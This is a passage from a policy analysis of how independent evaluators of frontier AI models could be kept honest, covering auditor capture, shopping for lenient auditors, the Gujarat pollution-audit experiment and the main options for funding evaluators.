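Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but warn that laws are coming faster than good designs for the institutions that would do it. Evaluators depend on companies for access and have social ties to their staff, and many share the companies' ideas about AI risk. An auditor who agrees with a company about which risks matter may overlook the same problems the company does, even if the company isn't paying the auditor.

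Kalkar and colleagues also see capture in the choice of which risks to cover. The Illinois law and the two federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models, while people more often suffer from ordinary failures, such as those in software that screens job applicants. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. They would rather have auditors examine particular uses of AI, including at the schools and businesses that buy it.

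The warning about access and social ties is well founded, but the argument about subject matter is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A school cannot find out whether the model behind its tutoring software could help someone make a virus, and if the developer fixes the problem, every customer benefits. A focus on catastrophe isn't good evidence of capture, because the UK institute independently chose a similar list of dangers. Two of the paper's authors also organise a project that develops methods for evaluating AI in everyday use, so they have some interest in a wider market for that work.

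Wider coverage need not take many specialists away from testing for severe dangers. An audit of a tutoring program, for example, needs teachers and experts on children more than virologists. Such audits would still compete with that testing for general evaluators and for the time of whoever oversees the auditors, so legislators would have to fund enough oversight for both.

Kalkar and colleagues borrow several protections from older institutions. One is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere to inspect the work of financial auditors. A similar body for AI would re-examine some audits chosen at random, some with especially high stakes, and any that had drawn credible complaints. Brundage and colleagues also want such a body. California's law requires IVOs to report every year on their methods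 and funding but does not require the agency to inspect individual audits. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). At the prices in the January proposal, an extra $3 million would pay to repeat only five to ten AAL-1 audits, although reading the auditors' working papers would be much cheaper.

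A company can also defeat an audit by withholding information. Michigan's auditor general tried to examine a computer system used by the state's unemployment agency, but the agency depended on the system's outside developer for data and could not supply complete and reliable records in time. Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to be able to report that they had too little evidence, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

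The evidence of industry influence on the California laws is mixed. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for private verification, as the bill's source. Industry associations opposed the 2025 version of the registry, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The finished laws require very little of companies, though companies did not simply write the rules for themselves.

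### Does competition make auditors better or worse?

Brundage and colleagues want many qualified auditors. They expect competition to encourage cheaper and better methods, and auditors with different approaches to catch more problems than a single firm would. An auditor's business also depends almost entirely on its reputation, so an exposed failure could ruin the firm.

Credit rating agencies had reputations to protect as well. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate securities. The banks wanted good ratings, and as Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors needed accurate ratings but had no say in which agency was chosen. They trusted the ratings, which did not reflect the real risk, and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

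The rules matter more than the number of auditors. Suppose, for example, that a company has a serious safety problem and each auditor has a 70 percent chance of finding it, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that the public sees only a clean report |
|---|---|
| One auditor, who publishes whatever it finds | 30% |
| Three auditors, and the company publishes the most favourable report | 66% |
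| Three auditors, who all publish | 3% |

Using the same three auditors more than doubles the chance of a misleading result in one case and nearly eliminates it in the other. If the auditors share training and opinions, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the benefit in the last row will shrink. A regulator could prevent the second arrangement by requiring auditors to register each engagement before starting work and report how it ended, even if the company cancelled it.

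SB 813 leaves developers some room to shop for a lenient auditor. A developer chooses which IVO to approach and may pay it market rates, though not on terms that depend on the result. The state will screen auditors first and can remove those who do poor work, which should keep out the worst ones, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of those that remain. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem. They want standard contracts that make such shopping harder, and urgent research into ways to stop auditors depending on their clients for money.

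Limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from one client could reduce competition. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of their income. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven to stay below 15 percent. If there are only 15 frontier developers and each hires one lead auditor, at most two firms could meet that limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could earn money from companies outside the frontier. Kalkar and colleagues want a wider market that includes audits of schools and businesses that use AI, which would provide that income and leave room for more than two firms.

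## Who appoints and pays the evaluator: a field experiment and the funding proposals

A cap on how much an auditor earns from one client makes the auditor less dependent on that client, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. For two years, about half of the industrial plants in the study could no longer choose or pay their pollution auditors. The auditors became much more honest, and the plants appear to have polluted less.

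### Auditors who did not measure

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

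Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

Technicians from independent engineering colleges then repeated the measurements at a sample of plants. For particles in the air, auditors had reported 73 percent of plants just below the legal limit and 7 percent above it. The technicians found 19 percent just below the limit and 59 percent above it.

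### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed a private audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
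- Technicians repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
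| Particle readings that technicians found there | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Auditors under the new rules still reported too many plants as just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less certain than the one on reporting. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

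The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions seem to have come from the dirtiest plants. Those plants were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times over.

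### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the researchers could not measure what each one contributed. They argue that some would do little alone. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If auditors were checked but not assigned to plants, one who wanted repeat business would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

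In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the two years, firms working under both were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant was under the new rules than when it was under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme, or from firms having more money overall.

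The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus started for everyone at the same time, so another change could have caused the jump. Late in the study, technicians made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Firms that had recently had such a visit reported more accurately at those plants, presumably because they realised someone might check them again.

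The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence for combining three measures, which are assigning auditors to companies, paying them with outside money and checking their work, but it did not test a pool financed by the audited companies.

### Repeating a capability test

An AI evaluator can favour a developer without fabricating results. If the evaluator spends little on elicitation, it saves money, and the model will probably score low, which pleases the developer. A flat fee from a central pool would not solve this, because the evaluator could keep whatever it didn't spend. Someone would still have to check the evaluator's work, as happened in Gujarat.

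Checking an evaluator's results is harder for AI. A technician can take a second air sample from the same chimney with the same instruments, but as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, the same input to an AI model can produce different outputs, so one test run is weak evidence. If a model completes a task 10 percent of the time and two honest evaluators each run the task 30 times, their success counts will differ by three or more over a quarter of the time.

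Differences in evaluators' skill can affect scores far more than chance does, as the earlier example of GPT-4 Turbo with better hacking tools showed. If a checker gets a much higher score than the original evaluator, the evaluator may have been lenient, careless or just less skilled.

To deal with this, a checker could first rerun the test with the original evaluator's prompts and tools to see whether the evaluator had reported its results honestly. It could then try to elicit more from the model to see how much the evaluator had missed. To reward accuracy, whoever pays could base a bonus on the evaluator's results on the planted models that Kalkar and colleagues suggest, because the payer would know for certain what was hidden in each one.

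### Are there enough evaluators to assign?

Random assignment works best when there are many auditors to draw from. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the scheme needed. AI has only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, and most can test for only some dangers. Suppose three organisations can test for help with biological weapons and one of them is lenient. A developer that chose its own evaluator could pick the lenient one every time, while a random draw would pick it a third of the time. But if one of the other two already works for the developer and the other is busy, the draw can only pick the lenient one.

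Checks also deter less when each evaluator does only a few tests. If checkers repeat one audit in five at random, a Gujarat audit team with the maximum of 15 plants has a 96 percent chance of being checked at least once in a year. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that does five tests a year has a 67 percent chance. Checkers would need to repeat about half of the AI tests to reach 96 percent. By the earlier estimate for the European rules, testing 15 flagship models a year for four dangers would occupy about 16 people, so repeating half of the tests would take eight more. The field could probably supply eight people, but it may not have enough virologists.

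Assigning a new evaluator every year would waste some of this scarce time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits, in which the auditor first has to learn how the client works. If an embedded evaluator needs two months to learn how a company works, those months take up 17 percent of a one-year assignment but only 6 percent of a three-year one.

A bigger difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close the dirtiest plants, which gave them reason to clean up after an honest report. Neither the British nor the American testing institute can stop a release, so better reports on AI models might change developers' behaviour less. The European AI Office is closer to the Gujarat regulator because it can order recalls.

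### Developers' fees

Raji and co-authors had already argued in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that the design of audits, which includes who pays for them, matters as much as the decision to hold them. They compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make algorithm developers accountable.

When a developer pays for a test, it usually decides which model to submit, to whom and when. But funding from fees grows with the amount of testing, and fees may attract developers that would otherwise have little outside testing. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists evaluations of models for xAI in 2025, and METR has published no separate report on xAI. However, Epoch AI mostly measures general ability, not danger.

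SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money for others. It says in each public report whether it received any, and never lets payment depend on the results. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. As SecureBio applies the standard:

- The evaluator chooses its methods and controls its own conclusions.
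- It asks for versions of the model without safeguards, and says publicly if its access was inadequate.
- A developer may remove confidential business information from a report but cannot remove unfavourable findings.
- The evaluator discloses other conflicts of interest as well as funding.

SecureBio also keeps some test tasks to itself. If a model does much better on the tasks others have seen than on the secret ones, the developer may have trained it for the test.

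Such standards help outsiders decide whom to trust. At an October 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said that there was no clear framework showing which evaluators were trustworthy in which areas. But even if an evaluator's fee this year does not depend on the result, a standard cannot guarantee it another contract.

A contract can also give an evaluator less than the standard describes. SecureBio normally publishes its own report alongside the company's, but it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its current review of part of Anthropic's risk report. SecureBio wrote its principles for tests of models, so they may not cover document reviews. The example still shows that an evaluator with good principles may have to choose between weaker terms and no access.

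### Donations

METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. This is stricter than a policy its founder described in Barnes, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, under which METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

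Barnes also listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives, and METR still uses a lot of it. METR could probably now pay for that use itself, but not for access to unreleased models, so refusing a company's money removes only part of the company's influence.

Under this arrangement, the evaluator has the most freedom to choose which models to test, at least after release. METR, for example, chose to test models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Donors influence the choice indirectly by deciding which evaluators to support. If they all worried only about AI systems escaping human control, nobody would pay for virologists to test for biological risks.

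### Public budgets

When public money pays for testing, officials choose which models to test, as far as their access allows. A public tester does not need a developer's business, but it does depend on politicians, who may want good results for a national industry or may cut the tester's budget.

Public testers can be unreliable too. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors in 1996 because people thought the state's own inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Governments can also spread the risk by paying outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute supports METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help with assessing loss of control. If a government gave several evaluators multi-year grants, one bad report would be less likely to cost an evaluator its income.

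### A fund paid for by the companies together

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The paper compares this arrangement to the first TÜV, a German technical inspection association. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up that association to inspect and insure boilers.

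Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that, at mid-2025 spending levels, this would be $10 million to $50 million for a top company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Donors could add more. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first companies together and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

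The fund would decide which evaluators qualify, based on their record and security, and which methods they may use. It would replace a company's evaluator after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. In the longer run, Koivula and Tlaie want formal accreditation, cheaper insurance for companies that undergo credible assessments, and laws that clarify who is liable for harm.

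The plan would stop a single company from dismissing an evaluator it disliked, but as long as payment is voluntary, several companies could still reduce their contributions together. The fund would be safer if a law required contributions or if companies committed to paying for several years.

A charge on capital spending would also fall unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, which would owe the fund more because they pay for the data centres. A charge on the computing used to train and run frontier models would be fairer.

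The Gujarat results support taking the choice of evaluator away from the company, but the scheme tested there also repeated a fifth of the measurements. Koivula and Tlaie mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work, though their plan does not include repeat tests. The fund should pay for repeat tests from the start.

### A mixture of funders

The 2026 forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes nonprofit evaluators funded by companies, governments and donors. No funder would dominate, and companies would have no board seats. The main aim is to make scores comparable. On one popular coding test, for example, Anthropic reported one model's results on 489 of the 500 tasks and later models' results on all 500, while OpenAI used 477. The post's author also wrote OpenAI's account of flaws in that test.

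Under this plan the developer would submit a model at least a week before release and tell the evaluator which tests to run. Letting the developer choose the tests is acceptable for comparing coding scores, but a developer worried about a model's biology results could leave out the biology tests. A week is also too short for most dangerous-capability tests.

The post argues that companies might volunteer once one of them does, because the others' refusal would then stand out. It cites the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, in which carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. The comparison is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because car buyers want to survive a crash, while a business that buys an AI model gains little from knowing that the model cannot help a stranger make a virus. As the post also suggests, governments and other large buyers could create some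 of the missing incentive by requiring outside tests before they sign contracts.

### Who would choose the models?

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who chooses the models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | The developer | The developer |
| Donations | The evaluator, with the developer's consent before release | The evaluator, with the developer's consent before release |
| Public budget | The government | Officials, from what companies offer or anyone can get, unless a law gives them access |
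| Pooled fund | The fund | Not specified |
| Mixture of funders | Not specified | The developer, which also names the tests |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | The law, according to what a plant makes and how much waste water it produces |

The experiment did not change which plants needed an audit or lead more of them to submit one. In each year, between 26 and 36 percent of the plants in each group filed no report. Some had closed or did not think the rules applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were among those that did not file. Changing how evaluators are paid would likewise not get an AI model tested if its developer refuses to let them in.

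A fund could avoid part of this problem by automatically testing all its members' flagship models. It could use the European Code's rules for deciding which models need outside tests, but choose the evaluator itself instead of letting the company choose. It should also keep some money for models that evaluators pick, including open-weight models from developers that contribute nothing to it.

Money would not be the main obstacle. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year, testing 15 flagships for four dangers would cost about $4 million in staff time, and repeating half of the tests would raise that to about $6 million. If six companies each paid $10 million a year, Koivula and Tlaie's lowest figure, the fund would have $60 million a year. It could spend much of the rest on building harder tests and training more evaluators, which would also give it a larger pool to assign from.
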